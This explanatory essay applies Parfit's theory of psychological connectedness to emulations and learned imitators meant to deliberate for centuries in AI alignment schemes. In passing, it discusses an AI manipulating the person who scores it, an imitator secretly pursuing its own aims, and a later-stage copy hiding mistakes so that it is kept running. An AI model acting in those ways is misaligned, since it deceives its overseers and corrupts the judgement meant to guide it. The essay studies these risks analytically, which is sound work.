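# Fading psychological connectedness and whether a long-running imitation remains the person copied

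## What does it mean for a person to be connected to a later self?

Personal identity over time is the relation that makes a person today the same individual as a person at some other date. Philosophers have disagreed about what it consists of since at least John Locke in the late seventeenth century. One influential group of theories holds that it consists of psychological links, such as the memories a person keeps, the plans she carries out, and the traits and convictions that last. These links become fewer over the years. A woman of seventy may remember little of what she did at twenty and share few of her old aims, but nobody doubts that she is the same woman.

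An ordinary life ends before psychological connectedness fades very far. It could fade much further in a mind that ran for centuries. Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence involve such a mind, a copy of a trusted person that would run on a computer and think for much longer than any human can.

Suppose engineers make a working copy of the mind of a fifty-year-old judge who has ruled fairly for twenty years, and the copy then deliberates for 300 years. This report calls the judge at the moment of copying the *original*, any running copy of her an *imitation*, and the imitation after the long run the *later stage*. The 300 years are *subjective time*, which is time as the imitation lives it. They could take less calendar time because a computer can run faster than a brain. At 100 times human speed they would take three years, and at 1,000 times they would take about 110 days, during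 which the judge's colleagues would hardly change.

### Emulations and learned imitators

Engineers might create an *emulation* of the judge by scanning her brain and simulating its workings on a computer. Or they might create a *learned imitator* by training a model on her rulings, letters and recorded speech until it could predict what she would say or do.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, make nearly the same distinction, using a definition from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation gives the same outputs because it runs the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model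 may closely match the diarist's style and opinions, but it is likely to fail on questions the text doesn't cover, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

That argument rests on how much information a diary can carry, and nobody has run the comparison. A judge also leaves more behind than a diarist does. But the worry still has some force in her case, since 300 years of deliberation would consist almost entirely of questions she never wrote about. Calling the copy an "emulation" doesn't guarantee that it is faithful either. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against the biological brain, so an emulation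 in their sense can be a poor one.

Nobody can emulate a human brain yet. The largest brain map to date, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026, covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. A map gives only the wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. They estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists would gather over five years, and notes open questions about its feasibility. Such a model would count as an emulation only if it reproduced the brain's internal causal processes as well as its activity. The learned imitator is the nearer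 prospect, since a crude one needs only text and a language model.

### The same judge, or one just like her

"The same" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit explained them with billiard balls. Two white balls are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its earlier self, but it is numerically identical to it, meaning that it is still one and the same ball. People mix the two senses when they say that a man is "no longer the same person" after an accident, meaning that this one man has changed.

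On its first day, a perfect emulation of the judge would be qualitatively identical to her. Theories of identity differ on whether it could also be numerically identical to her. Later in the run, the emulation might still be the same individual it was at the start, yet resemble its earlier self very little.

How much the numerical question matters depends on what one thinks identity is. *Reductionism* is the view that a person's identity over time consists in physical and psychological facts, with no further fact, such as a soul, beyond them. Parfit added that one can state all these facts impersonally, without presupposing that the person at the two times is the same. He compared people to clubs. Suppose a club meets for some years and then stops, and later a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the rules do not settle whether this is the old club or a new one,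 there may be no answer, even though everyone knows who met, when, and under what rules. Parfit called such a question empty. A reductionist can likewise say that somebody who knew every physical and psychological link between the judge and the later stage would know all there was to know, even if "is it still her?" had no yes-or-no answer.

Parfit admitted that most people find this hard to accept. In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), he counted Locke, Hume and several twentieth-century philosophers on his side, listed Joseph Butler and Thomas Reid among his opponents, and placed himself in the minority. The vocabulary below is his, but one can use most of it without taking his side. Someone who believes in souls, for example, can still count the memories that connect a person to a later self.

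### Connectedness

A direct psychological link connects a mental state or act at one time to a mental state or act at another. Parfit's examples in *Later selves and moral principles* are a memory and the experience remembered, an intention and the later act that carries it out, and different expressions of one lasting character trait. In *Reasons and Persons* he added any belief, desire or other feature that a person continues to have. The judge at fifty has one such link to herself at forty if she remembers a trial she heard then, and another if she still makes a point of hearing out the party without a lawyer.

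*Connectedness* means that such links hold between a person at two times. It comes in degrees, since there may be several thousand links or only one, and they may be strong or weak. It weakens unevenly over time. Parfit thought that a person is about as closely connected to herself in five days as to herself in five minutes, and that even five years might make no difference. Over fifty years the connection is clearly weaker.

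In a note to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit conceded that there are many ways to count the links and that some should weigh more than others. He gave more weight to distinctive links, those that differ from person to person. Every English speaker remembers how to speak English, so those memories don't tie the judge to one later mind rather than another. The same goes for her knowledge of court procedure, which any competent judge has. Her particular sense of when to believe a witness would count for more. Parfit offered no scale for the weighting, so any single figure for how connected two stages are depends on choices that his theory leaves open.

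Parfit defined *strong connectedness* by a threshold: the number of direct links over a day must be at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. He stipulated the figure of half because connectedness has degrees and nobody can plausibly say exactly how much is enough.

### Why the links do not add up

If the imitation is strongly connected to itself from each day to the next, it does not follow that it is strongly connected from the first day to the last. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid showed in 1785 why this kind of inference fails. He was arguing against Locke, whom he read as holding that a person is the same as some earlier person if, and only if, she remembers that person's experiences.

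The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* describes a boy who is flogged at school for robbing an orchard, grows up to be a brave officer who captures an enemy standard in his first campaign, and becomes a general late in life. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. By Locke's rule, which makes memory the test of identity, the officer is the boy and the general is the officer. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so the general is the boy. But the general doesn't remember the flogging, so by the same rule he is not the boy, and the theory contradicts itself.

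Reid concluded that memory is evidence of identity, not what identity consists in, and that identity cannot be explained in simpler terms. Parfit concluded only that direct memory cannot be identity, because it does not carry over from boy to officer to general. The officer still links the other two, so Parfit defined *continuity* as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The general is continuous with the boy even if he remembers nothing of being the boy.

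Strong connectedness breaks down over a chain just as memory does. Suppose an ordinary day carries 4,000 links, so that 2,000 are enough for strong connectedness. A mind that kept 3,000 links each day and replaced the 1,000 oldest would be strongly connected from each day to the next, yet after four days it would have none of its original links. No human mind changes nearly that fast. The invented figures show only that every step can meet the threshold while the first and last selves share no links.

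Parfit gave an extreme example of this point about memory, in which someone learns that in two days' time she will remember only tomorrow's experiences. She will still have continuity of memory, because each day she will remember the day before. If the judge's imitation had that kind of memory for its whole run of three hundred years, or roughly 110,000 days, it would recall each day only the previous day's deliberation. The chain of memories would run unbroken back to the day of the copying, but the later stage would not remember any trials.

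Most people would deeply regret such a loss, and Parfit thought this regret was a good reason to reject the view that only continuity matters. He thought that connectedness and continuity both matter and knew of no argument for ranking one above the other. He did not consider memory the most valuable link, and wrote that he would rather have amnesia than surgery that left him with a quite different and obnoxious character. People who rely on the judge would probably agree. They could more easily forgive an imitation that had forgotten her cases than one that had stopped caring whether both sides got a hearing, even though both imitations could have the same number of links to her.

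Continuity passes along a chain of selves only if every step goes in the same direction through time. If engineers made two imitations of the judge on the same afternoon, both would be continuous with her but not with each other.

### Relation R and successive selves

Parfit used the name *Relation R* for psychological connectedness and continuity together, with the right kind of cause. The requirement about the cause matters a good deal for copies. In one of his examples, a climber's companion shouts something just before a fall that knocks the climber unconscious. The companion later tells him what the shout was, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, and his impression is accurate, but it isn't a memory in the ordinary sense, because it came from the companion's report and not from the experience.

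A learned imitator's recollections of the judge's career would be like the climber's, because they would come from records of it. An emulation's would come from a scan of the traces that the events of her career left in her brain. Someone who insists on the normal cause, a living brain that goes on existing, will reject both. Someone who accepts any reliable cause will accept a good scan, and might accept a learned imitator to the extent that its training reliably carried over what was in her mind. Parfit held that any cause would do.

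Parfit imagined people with everlasting bodies whose direct and distinctive links last only for limited periods, such as 500 years. (The figure was part of the story, not an estimate of how long human links could last.) When one of these people says "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", listeners cannot assume, as we could, that the speaker remembers the trip, has the same character as the traveller, or is still pursuing any of the same plans. Parfit proposed that such people speak of *successive selves*, drawing boundaries where connectedness is markedly weak and using "an earlier self" for the part of the life before a boundary. He let the speaker decide exactly where to place the boundaries. In these terms, the later stage might call the judge an earlier self, or only an ancestor if no distinctive link were left.

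### Identity, obligation and trust

A complete list of the links between the judge and the later stage would not settle whether they are the same person. It would also leave open whether the later stage inherits her obligations, such as a promise she made before the copying, and whether it deserves the trust she earned.

Philosophers have often hoped that explaining what makes someone the same person over time would settle practical questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* lists moral responsibility, compensation, advance directives and concern for one's own future among the matters to which identity seems relevant. But Shoemaker (2007), in *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, found powerful objections to four assumptions behind attempts to connect identity with these concerns, and thought the project could continue only in a much altered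 form.

Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, attributes to Shoemaker and Eric Olson the stronger position that numerical identity is irrelevant to moral responsibility and self-concern. Olson ties identity to the biological processes that keep a human being alive, but psychological continuity might matter for responsibility even without those processes. An emulation has no biological life, so on this view it could fail to be the judge and still be responsible for what she did. Gurba disagrees and argues that any account of identity over time has ethical consequences.

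Whoever is right about that, ordinary cases show that the three questions can have different answers. An executor must see that a dead woman's debts are paid, but is a different person from her. A judge who starts taking bribes at sixty is still the person who ruled fairly at fifty and is still bound by the promises she made then, but she no longer deserves trust. Her replacement may deserve complete trust, despite being someone else who made none of those promises.

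## Why would anyone trust an imitation to think for centuries?

Proposals to have an imitation of a person think for centuries come from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Nobody can write down everything they want in a form that a machine could follow, and a powerful system that followed a slightly wrong list could do great harm. In the approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, the designers instead describe a process for finding out what is good, and the AI takes its goal from the result.

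*Indirect decision theory*, an essay that builds on this idea, expresses it as a formula. The value U(w) of a possible world w is how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection, and the AI should choose the action that maximizes the expected value of U. Most of the difficulty is in defining "idealized". An afternoon's reflection would hardly improve on a person's present opinions, and a person who reflected for as long as the subject deserves might die before she finished. An imitation would have the time, but the verdict would be that of the imitation after its long reflection, and the AI would act on it whether or not the original person would have agreed.

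### Letting a simulated person set the goal

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to make the idea exact. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, defined an AI's goal through a hypothetical person's deliberation. The definition has four steps:

1. Specify a particular person mathematically, for example as a brain emulation, so that a program could in principle work out how she would respond to anything.
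2. Place her in a simulated environment, also fully specified, and give her an extremely powerful computer.
3. Let her deliberate for a very long time. She can use the computer for research, or to build helpers that are better at the problem than she is.
4. Take the number that she finally gives as output. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

The number can depend on what the AI does, because the person can use her computer to work out how the AI behaves and then score it. Christiano later described a similar scheme in which people review all of the AI's inputs and outputs. After a very long time, they rate its conduct from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that nothing morally relevant happens.

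Since the AI only has to reason about what the program would probably output, nobody has to run it, much as a mathematician can show that a huge number is even without writing out its digits. Early readers worried that in practice an AI might instead use enormous resources to compute the output directly. The 300 years of deliberation would then really happen, rather than the later stage existing only as something the AI predicts.

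Either way, the scheme relies on the later stage being like the original. Suppose the judge is the person in step 1. Nobody consults her again after the program begins, so any change in what her simulation cares about during step 3 goes straight into the AI's goal. An ordinary judge whose values drifted would still face appeals, colleagues and retirement, but the simulated judge would face only the checks she built for herself, and she would be choosing them while her values drifted.

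Isolation helps protect the person inside from being influenced by the AI she is scoring. She may need to examine the AI closely to score it, which gives it a way to influence her towards a score that is easy to achieve. Defenders of the scheme replied that the program should take no input from the AI, and that the person inside should examine the AI only once she knows how to do so safely. The later stage must then rely on its own judgement to protect that judgement from the AI.

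Christiano claimed only that the scheme was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not present it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He later gave a reason for doubt that is directly relevant to fading connectedness. People in a hypothetical environment might be very unlike anyone in the real world, and so might reach bad conclusions, or at least conclusions different from ours.

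### Keeping real people safe while they think

Christiano's later version replaces the hypothetical person with the people who actually exist. The AI keeps them safe and lets them deliberate however they like. Meanwhile, it gathers resources and keeps options open, and once they have decided, it does what they ask. The AI also takes over the supporting role that the powerful computer played in the 2012 version, so it is no longer isolated from the people whose conclusions define its goal.

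That creates an obvious temptation. If the AI's goal were simply whatever people concluded, it could succeed by manipulating them into concluding something easy. Christiano's tentative remedy was to ask people about short stretches of their own lives. For each stretch, perhaps an hour, a person considers who she has become and says how much of what she values was lost in the change, from 0 to 100 percent. Much later, when people understand the world better than the original AI did, they give a final score F to the outcome. The AI's utility is the product of the final score and the fractions kept at each step:

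U = F × (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × … × (1 − lₙ)

Here lᵢ is the loss in stretch i. Christiano multiplied the scores because a sum would let good hours make up for a catastrophic one. If someone killed the judge at noon and replaced her with an obedient robot, the loss for that hour would be total and the product would be zero, no matter how content the robot was afterwards.

He thought the method of combining the scores had many problems, and one of them shows up over a long run. Three hundred years contain about 2.6 million hours, so if each hour lost one part in a million of what mattered, only about 7 percent would be left at the end. To keep half, the average hourly loss would have to stay below about one part in 3.8 million. Nobody can notice a loss that small, so a person reporting on every hour would put down zero almost every time. The test could catch a murder or a sudden brainwashing,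 which is what Christiano wanted it for, but it could easily miss a slow drift that took away nearly everything. It also ignores any change that the person approves of, however large.

In a related form of the proposal, people today defer to people a little later, who defer to people later still. Christiano wanted everyone in this chain to be very similar to the humans who would really exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. He was wary of relying on very alien humans because they might behave strangely and an AI would find them hard to reason about. His condition is similar to requiring that connectedness stay high, but people in the chain would only have to resemble people in general and would not need links to any particular person.

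He also saw that the people at the far end might have a reason to hide mistakes. If they realised that something had gone wrong long ago, admitting it could lead the AI to choose a different course, on which they would never exist. A later stage of the judge would have a similar reason if the engineers used its report on its own history to decide whether to keep it running.

Using real people does not avoid long-running imitations, because anyone who wanted to deliberate for centuries would have a strong reason to move to an emulation, if only for the speed.

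### Uploading as a route to alignment

In Christiano's schemes, the deliberating person supplies a goal and a separate AI acts on it. Cole Wyeth proposed that the imitation should be the AI. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) begins with an argument that a less capable agent can in principle have a more capable one on its side. For example, an emulation of someone's scanned brain that runs faster than the brain could get more thinking done than the original, yet it would start with the same concerns.

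His evidence was largely his own case. He expected that he would not exploit his emulation and that, as an emulation, he would not plot against his original. Both would want to protect his family and friends, prevent human extinction and find out whether P equals NP, a famous open problem about what computers can solve efficiently. But he also wanted to take part in these projects himself. It was unclear how far an emulation's participation would satisfy the original's wish to do so, though he judged that it would to a substantial degree.

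He then separated two claims about emulations, which he also calls uploads:

- *Weak upload sufficiency* holds that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. Even if it became the most powerful agent in the world, it would protect her and would not want any successor to harm her.
- *Strong upload sufficiency* holds that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, to the point where the emulation acts for the desires that the original had before the upload, even when those desires concern only her own welfare.

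Wyeth was confident of the weak claim, but he allowed exceptions, such as an emulation that someone ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. At 10,000 times human speed, the judge's 300 years would take about eleven days. He expected competent schemes to avoid driving an emulation insane in this way. He thought the strong claim was approximately true of some people and false of others, since nothing forces a person to cooperate with her own copy.

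A long deliberation needs strong sufficiency, but Wyeth suspected that under most conditions it would eventually decay into weak sufficiency, or perhaps into something worse. Without deliberate countermeasures, he wrote, an emulation from a single upload would tend to drift away from the original person's state of mind. It would have to keep studying her just to understand her goals, let alone share them.

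This is a large concession, because the extra thinking time that gives the emulation its advantage also makes it drift. While the judge sleeps for eight hours, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed does eleven months of thinking and ages eleven months. Studying her also becomes awkward at that speed, because the emulation can observe less than nine hours of her life in each subjective year. But so little calendar time would pass that the judge would still be there at the end, almost unchanged, for the emulation's later stage to talk to.

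Weak sufficiency would not be enough for the work either, because a later stage could care about the judge without sharing her judgement. It could guard her life devotedly and no longer care whether both sides got a hearing. It would still count as caring about its original, but litigants would be foolish to rely on it.

Several commenters on the post raised concerns about the long timescale. One said he could imagine a version of himself, after hundreds of years of value drift, that he would find horrifying and no longer regard as himself. Wyeth answered that adult minds are fairly stable and that people usually approve of how their values change. But a change people approve of may still be harmful. His claim about stability is also based on lives of ordinary length, and a 300-year run would be several times longer.

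He accepted the risk because he had never seen a convincing plan for alignment other than uploading, and he thought it might be impossible to make a perfectly aligned successor any other way. He argued that a person's values may be about as complicated as her whole mind, so that nothing simpler than running the mind would reveal them exactly. An AI that tried to serve her without a brain scan would have to keep learning about her until it contained something like an emulation, which is what "more steps" means in his title.

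He also doubted that emulations could compete with other AI systems without changing. They would probably need to become more rational, and perhaps eventually redesign themselves. A judge who kept improving her own mind would add large, intentional changes to the slow ones that deliberation alone might cause.

### What no human has ever done

Trusting a learned imitator requires a further argument, because nobody has copied the workings of a brain into it. Michael K. Cohen and Marcus Hutter, whose work Wyeth discusses, argued in 2025 that imitation learning is probably existentially safe, meaning it is unlikely to cause human extinction. A good imitator assigns a very low probability to anything that the people it imitates would almost never do. No human has ever wiped out humanity, so an accurate imitator of humans would be very unlikely to do so.

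Whether the system can be trusted depends largely on how accurately it imitates the judge, and Wyeth suspected that very large neural networks would not be safe by default. He took one reason from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, who compares the imitator to an alien actress. Predicting the judge generally takes more computation than behaving like her, because a predictor has to work out how likely each possible remark is, while an imitator only has to produce one remark she might plausibly make. Since training rewards prediction, the resulting system might be cleverer than the judge and play her part while having aims of its own.

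Wyeth accepted the argument but thought the problem solvable. If what the program could observe fully determined a person's next action, predicting her would be no harder than simulating her, and training might then produce a simulation. He suggested supplying recordings of brain activity along with the person's behaviour to bring the task closer to that condition. Designers would make the recordings increasingly outdated as training went on, so that the program had to anticipate her choices rather than read them from the recordings. He also advised against starting from a large existing model, which might already be much more capable than the person.

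Even if all of that worked, and the imitator predicted the judge perfectly on every day of her actual life, the record of human behavior would still cover only human lifespans. More than 100 billion people have lived, but none is known to have passed the age of 122. An imitation of a fifty-year-old would reach that age after 72 subjective years, which would be in its fourth week if it ran at 1,000 times human speed. For the other 228 years of the run, about three-quarters of it, the imitation would be older than any human is known to have been.

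So "no human has done this" is strong evidence about the first decades but much weaker evidence about the rest. We could extend it by assuming that people do not become more dangerous as they age. Violent crime falls steeply after early adulthood, which is mildly encouraging, but older people have ageing bodies and live among families and neighbours, unlike the imitation. There is no human behaviour to copy for the later centuries, so the imitator would have to extrapolate. Even a perfect record of the judge's life would not show whether it was doing so correctly.

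Wyeth recognised part of this difficulty when he wrote that running a learned emulation safely for a long time would require a good theory of how systems generalize while they continue to learn. The imitator must copy how the judge would change as well as how she behaves now. If it learns from experience differently than she does, it could match her exactly on the first day and then drift in a direction she never would have.

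Another weakness of the record is that almost everyone in it lacked the means to end humanity, so we can't tell from it how many would have done so if they could. People who hand their hardest moral questions to the judge's imitation also want good answers, and an imitation that would never kill anyone might still give terrible ones.

### Many short runs in place of one long one

Perhaps no single copy has to run for centuries. Some of Christiano's other schemes split a hard question into smaller ones, give each to a simulated person for a short time, and combine the answers into an answer to the original question. If the judge worked this way, a fresh copy of her could handle each piece for an hour and then stop. Every copy would be about as closely connected to her as she is to herself from one hour to the next.

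Critics asked where the first *benign* agent in such a system would come from, meaning roughly an agent that doesn't work against people's interests. Ordinary humans may not qualify, because some inputs could mislead or corrupt them, and a simulated human could drift. In an online exchange, one supporter of Christiano's approach sketched how a proof of safety might go. It is a proof by induction, which shows that something holds at the start and that each step preserves it:

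1. Begin with naturally occurring questions, meaning those that could reach the system from the rest of the world.
2. Show that these are very unlikely to change the person's values significantly within an hour.
3. Add every smaller question that she could produce by spending an hour dividing up one of these, then every question that she could produce from those, and so on.
4. Show that she never deliberately turns a harmless question into a corrupting one.
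5. Guard against accidents by running each step many times with different random variations and taking a vote.

If all this holds, no question anywhere in the system corrupts anyone, so no copy with altered values contributes. The supporter thought the argument clearly worked for problems in the board game Go and for mathematical conjectures, which are very unlikely to change anyone's values. He also found it plausible for most ordinary pages of text, because writing a page that corrupts its reader takes effort, and the simulated person would not want to make that effort unless something had already corrupted her. He called the sketch sloppy and meant it only to show that a positive argument for safety might be possible.

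One of the three difficulties the reply raised was hostile outsiders. Someone with a model of the judge and fairly crude search methods might find a page that corrupts her within the hour, so the system would be safe only if its owners were well ahead of everyone else.

Another objection concerned the purpose of the scheme. To match what one person could achieve in years of thought, the short-lived copies must pass information to each other. If one of them has a mistaken philosophical epiphany and writes it down persuasively, the others will read it. Voting among the copies removes random errors, but it can amplify errors to which the person is prone. To take invented percentages, suppose a copy makes some random slip 1 percent of the time. A vote among three independent copies would get the wrong result about once in 3,400 votes. But if a bad argument persuades each copy 60 percent of the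 time, a majority of 101 independent copies would accept it about 98 percent of the time.

Each copy would start from the same scan, with the judge's memories and character intact, so the drift would build up in the notes that the copies left for one another. A fresh copy might follow those notes to a conclusion that the judge would have rejected if she had encountered it without them. Restarting from the scan therefore keeps each copy psychologically connected to the judge, but doesn't guarantee the same for the work as a whole.

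The last objection was that the system's answers would affect later questions, which would then no longer be naturally occurring in the sense the proof needs. A patient attacker could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and use the answers to put together a corrupting page. The supporter called all three objections reasonable and thought this one was probably the most serious for his argument.

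The critic's underlying complaint was that nobody can prove such a system safe without first understanding what makes philosophical reasoning sound. A simulated person who deliberates about values will come across new philosophical arguments, some of which ought to change her mind. A safety proof would have to distinguish these from arguments that merely corrupt her. The critic did not rule out some surprising way around the problem, and granted that Christiano had done more than almost anyone to acknowledge it. The supporter said he had no good response and would think about it.

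## How much connectedness would be left after centuries?

In a single 300-year run, the judge's imitation would never go back to its scan, so nothing would renew its psychological connections to her. Nobody knows how fast those connections would fade. A simple model can show which assumptions matter most, and studies of ageing people give some idea of how realistic those assumptions are.

### A model with three kinds of link

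Suppose the judge's links to later stages are of three kinds: episodic memories (memories of particular events, such as a trial), character traits, and core values, such as her insistence that both sides get a hearing. Each kind has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each also has a half-life, the time it takes for half of the links of that kind to disappear. After t subjective years, the share of connectedness left is

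C(t) = w₁ × 2^(−t/10) + w₂ × 2^(−t/60) + w₃ × 2^(−t/100)

The half-lives here are 10 years for memories, 60 for traits and 100 for values. They are purely illustrative, and so is their order. With equal weights they give these results:

| Years since copying | Memories left | Traits left | Values left | Total connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 89% | 93% | 77% |
| 50 | 3% | 56% | 71% | 43% |
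| 100 | 0.1% | 31% | 50% | 27% |
| 200 | 0.0001% | 10% | 25% | 12% |
| 300 | 0.0000001% | 3% | 12.5% | 5% |

Three hundred years is thirty half-lives for memories, but only five for traits and three for values. If the judge had 100,000 memories at the moment of copying, the chance that even one would survive is about 1 in 11,000.

The total depends on how much weight each kind of connection gets, which Parfit left open. Practically nothing would remain if only memory counted. Counting only values would give one-eighth, the highest total any weighting could produce, because values last longest.

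The model overestimates the remaining connectedness in some ways. It assumes a perfect copy, but a learned imitator that started with 80 percent of the judge's links would end with about 4 percent instead of 5. It also leaves out intentions, which often end when the person carries them out. The model may underestimate connectedness in other ways, because it assumes that lost links never return and that a fifty-year-old memory is as likely to disappear next year as one from last week.

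### Why the chain never breaks

On these assumptions, the imitation would lose about 0.02 percent of its memories, 0.003 percent of its traits and 0.002 percent of its values each day. If all three are weighted equally, it would keep more than 99.99 percent of its links from one day to the next. Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness is half the links that hold over an ordinary day. The imitation would easily meet it on each of its 110,000 days, as long as it formed new links as fast as it lost old ones. Continuity would therefore never break, even though the imitation would have lost 95 percent of its connectedness to the judge by the end.

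Raising the threshold above one half would hardly help, because the judge's imitation loses so little on any one day that it would pass even at 99.9 percent. In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, Gustafsson repeats an objection by the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, who could not see why one half should have any special significance. Gustafsson adds that a cut-off makes more sense for identity, which is all or nothing, than for what matters in survival, which plausibly comes in degrees.

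The threshold could also miss a sudden, drastic change. With equal weights, an imitation that lost all its core values overnight would still have two-thirds of its links, and so would count as strongly connected to itself the day before.

The model also gives no natural date at which one self ends and another begins. Total connectedness falls below half after about 37 years, but nothing special happens to the imitation at that point. Parfit recognised that talk of successive selves suits only cases with a sharp discontinuity. He wrote that when connectedness declines smoothly, we have to talk directly about its degrees.

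### If some values never fade

So far, every link is at risk for as long as the imitation runs. Suppose instead that 40 percent of the judge's core values are permanent, and only the other 60 percent fade, with the same half-life of 100 years. The share of her values left after 300 years is then

40% + 60% × 2^(−300/100) = 47.5%

That is nearly four times as much as without the floor. Total connectedness, with equal weights, rises from 5 percent to about 17 percent.

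Over centuries, whether a floor exists matters more than how fast the other values fade. If the half-life of values doubled to 200 years and there were no floor, 35 percent would remain after 300 years and only 3 percent after 1,000. With the floor, the half-life of the other values could drop to 50 years and the later stage would still have 41 percent after 300 years and 40 percent after 1,000.

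The floor doesn't have to be permanent, as long as a good share of the links last much longer than the run. For example, if the protected values had a half-life of 1,000 years, the later stage would still have about 40 percent of the judge's values after 300 years.

A floor would be very hard to detect within a human lifetime. At first, the values with a 40 percent floor would fade almost exactly like a set with no floor and a half-life of 179 years. For the first fifty years, the shares left never differ by more than half a percentage point, which is too little for any realistic study of people's values to detect. After 300 years, the shares are 47.5 percent with the floor and 31 percent without it, and after 1,000 years they are 40 and 2 percent. Researchers who followed people for half a century could fit either curve to their results and would learn very little about which one a much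 longer run would follow.

### School Spanish after fifty years

Some human memories seem to stop fading beyond a certain point, at least for several decades. In *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested the Spanish reading comprehension, vocabulary and grammar of 733 people who had learned the language in school up to 50 years earlier. He also asked how much they had used it since. The great majority had practised so little that he could find no significant effect of practice.

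Their knowledge of Spanish declined exponentially for the first three to six years. What remained then stayed the same for up to 30 years, before a final decline. Bahrick's analysis suggested that any given piece of Spanish lasted either less than six years or more than 25. He inferred that some of their Spanish had entered a lasting state, which he called "permastore", during the original training. People who had studied Spanish to a higher level and earned better grades had more in permastore.

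A constant half-life cannot produce this pattern. With a half-life of ten years, nearly half of the original memories would disappear between the sixth year and the twenty-fifth, but Bahrick found no losses in that period. The model could therefore greatly underestimate how much the judge would remember of anything learned thoroughly.

Even the final decline may not be due to the passage of time. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope discussed a similar drop in a study of memory for names and faces. The drop appeared after 47 years, when the subjects were in their late sixties, so it could be due to ageing. An emulation might avoid such a decline if its engineers did not simulate ageing.

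But Spanish vocabulary is general knowledge, not memory of events, and Parfit gave less weight to links that many people share. If the judge's knowledge of court procedure also never faded below a certain level, the later stage might still know how to run a trial but remember none of the trials she ran.

### Personality from youth to old age

Psychologists usually measure the stability of a trait by correlating people's early scores with their later ones. The correlation is high if people who were more conscientious than their peers at the start still are decades later, and zero if the early scores don't predict the later ones at all.

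One study covers most of a lifetime. In about 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils aged about 14 on self-confidence, perseverance, stability of moods, conscientiousness, originality and desire to excel. For *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), Harris, Brett and colleagues traced as many of the pupils as possible, and 174 agreed to take part. At about 77, they rated themselves on the same six characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too.

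No characteristic showed a significant positive correlation across the 63 years. A more complex model that allowed for differences between raters gave stability estimates of 0.26 for moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness. The estimate for conscientiousness fell just short of statistical significance, and even the estimate for moods was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.50.

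These results probably make personality look less stable than it is. The teachers rated each characteristic on only one five-point scale, and their ratings partly reflected the pupils' intelligence. At 77, people's self-ratings agreed only moderately with ratings by their friends or relatives (correlations of 0.26 to 0.48). If two people rating the same person at the same time disagree that much, a teacher's rating from 1950 could hardly match a later one closely, even if the pupil had never changed.

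The judge would also be fifty when copied, well past the rapid changes of adolescence. Harris and colleagues describe an earlier study closer to her case. In 1947, 281 middle-aged men completed a personality questionnaire, and 99 of them completed it again thirty years later, at an average age of 77. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 across the 13 scales. A study of Harvard graduates covered a longer period, from about age 22 to 67, and found lower correlations of 0.19 to 0.38 for three traits.

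Putting any of these numbers into the model would be a mistake. A correlation of 0.26 does not mean that people kept 26 percent of a trait. Correlations compare people with one another, so they don't capture a change that everyone shares equally. If engineers ran imitations of ten judges and all ten became harsher by the same amount, the correlation between their early and late severity would still be perfect.

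Such shared changes do happen. Rodica Damian led a study of people at 16 and again at 66 and found that their rankings on each trait stayed fairly consistent, according to Neuroscience News' *16 Going On 66*. On average, however, they became more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, though some individuals changed in harmful ways.

Damian's study also measured something close to Parfit's distinctive links. A personality profile is the pattern of a person's stronger and weaker traits. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) reports a stability of 0.37 for the whole profile over 50 years. But people's profiles have a lot in common, and the stability of what made each person's profile differ from the typical one was only 0.17. A later stage that kept only the common part of the judge's profile would resemble many other people about as much as it resembled her.

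None of these studies measured core values. Conscientiousness is perhaps the closest trait, but a judge can remain very conscientious while changing her mind about what justice requires. The 100-year half-life and 40 percent floor for core values therefore have even less evidence than the figures for memory and traits.

### How connected people expect to be

Researchers can also ask people how connected they feel to their future selves. In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (2010), Bartels and Rips asked 39 undergraduates to compare themselves now with the people they expected to be in 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. The students considered traits such as their personalities, beliefs, values and goals, and rated the similarity from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). In a second study, 28 undergraduates answered by adjusting how far two circles overlapped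 on a screen.

In both studies, ratings fell as the future self became more distant. In the first study, they fell less in the later intervals, even though those intervals were longer. This flattening fits a constant half-life and a floor equally well, and forty years is too short to tell which is right.

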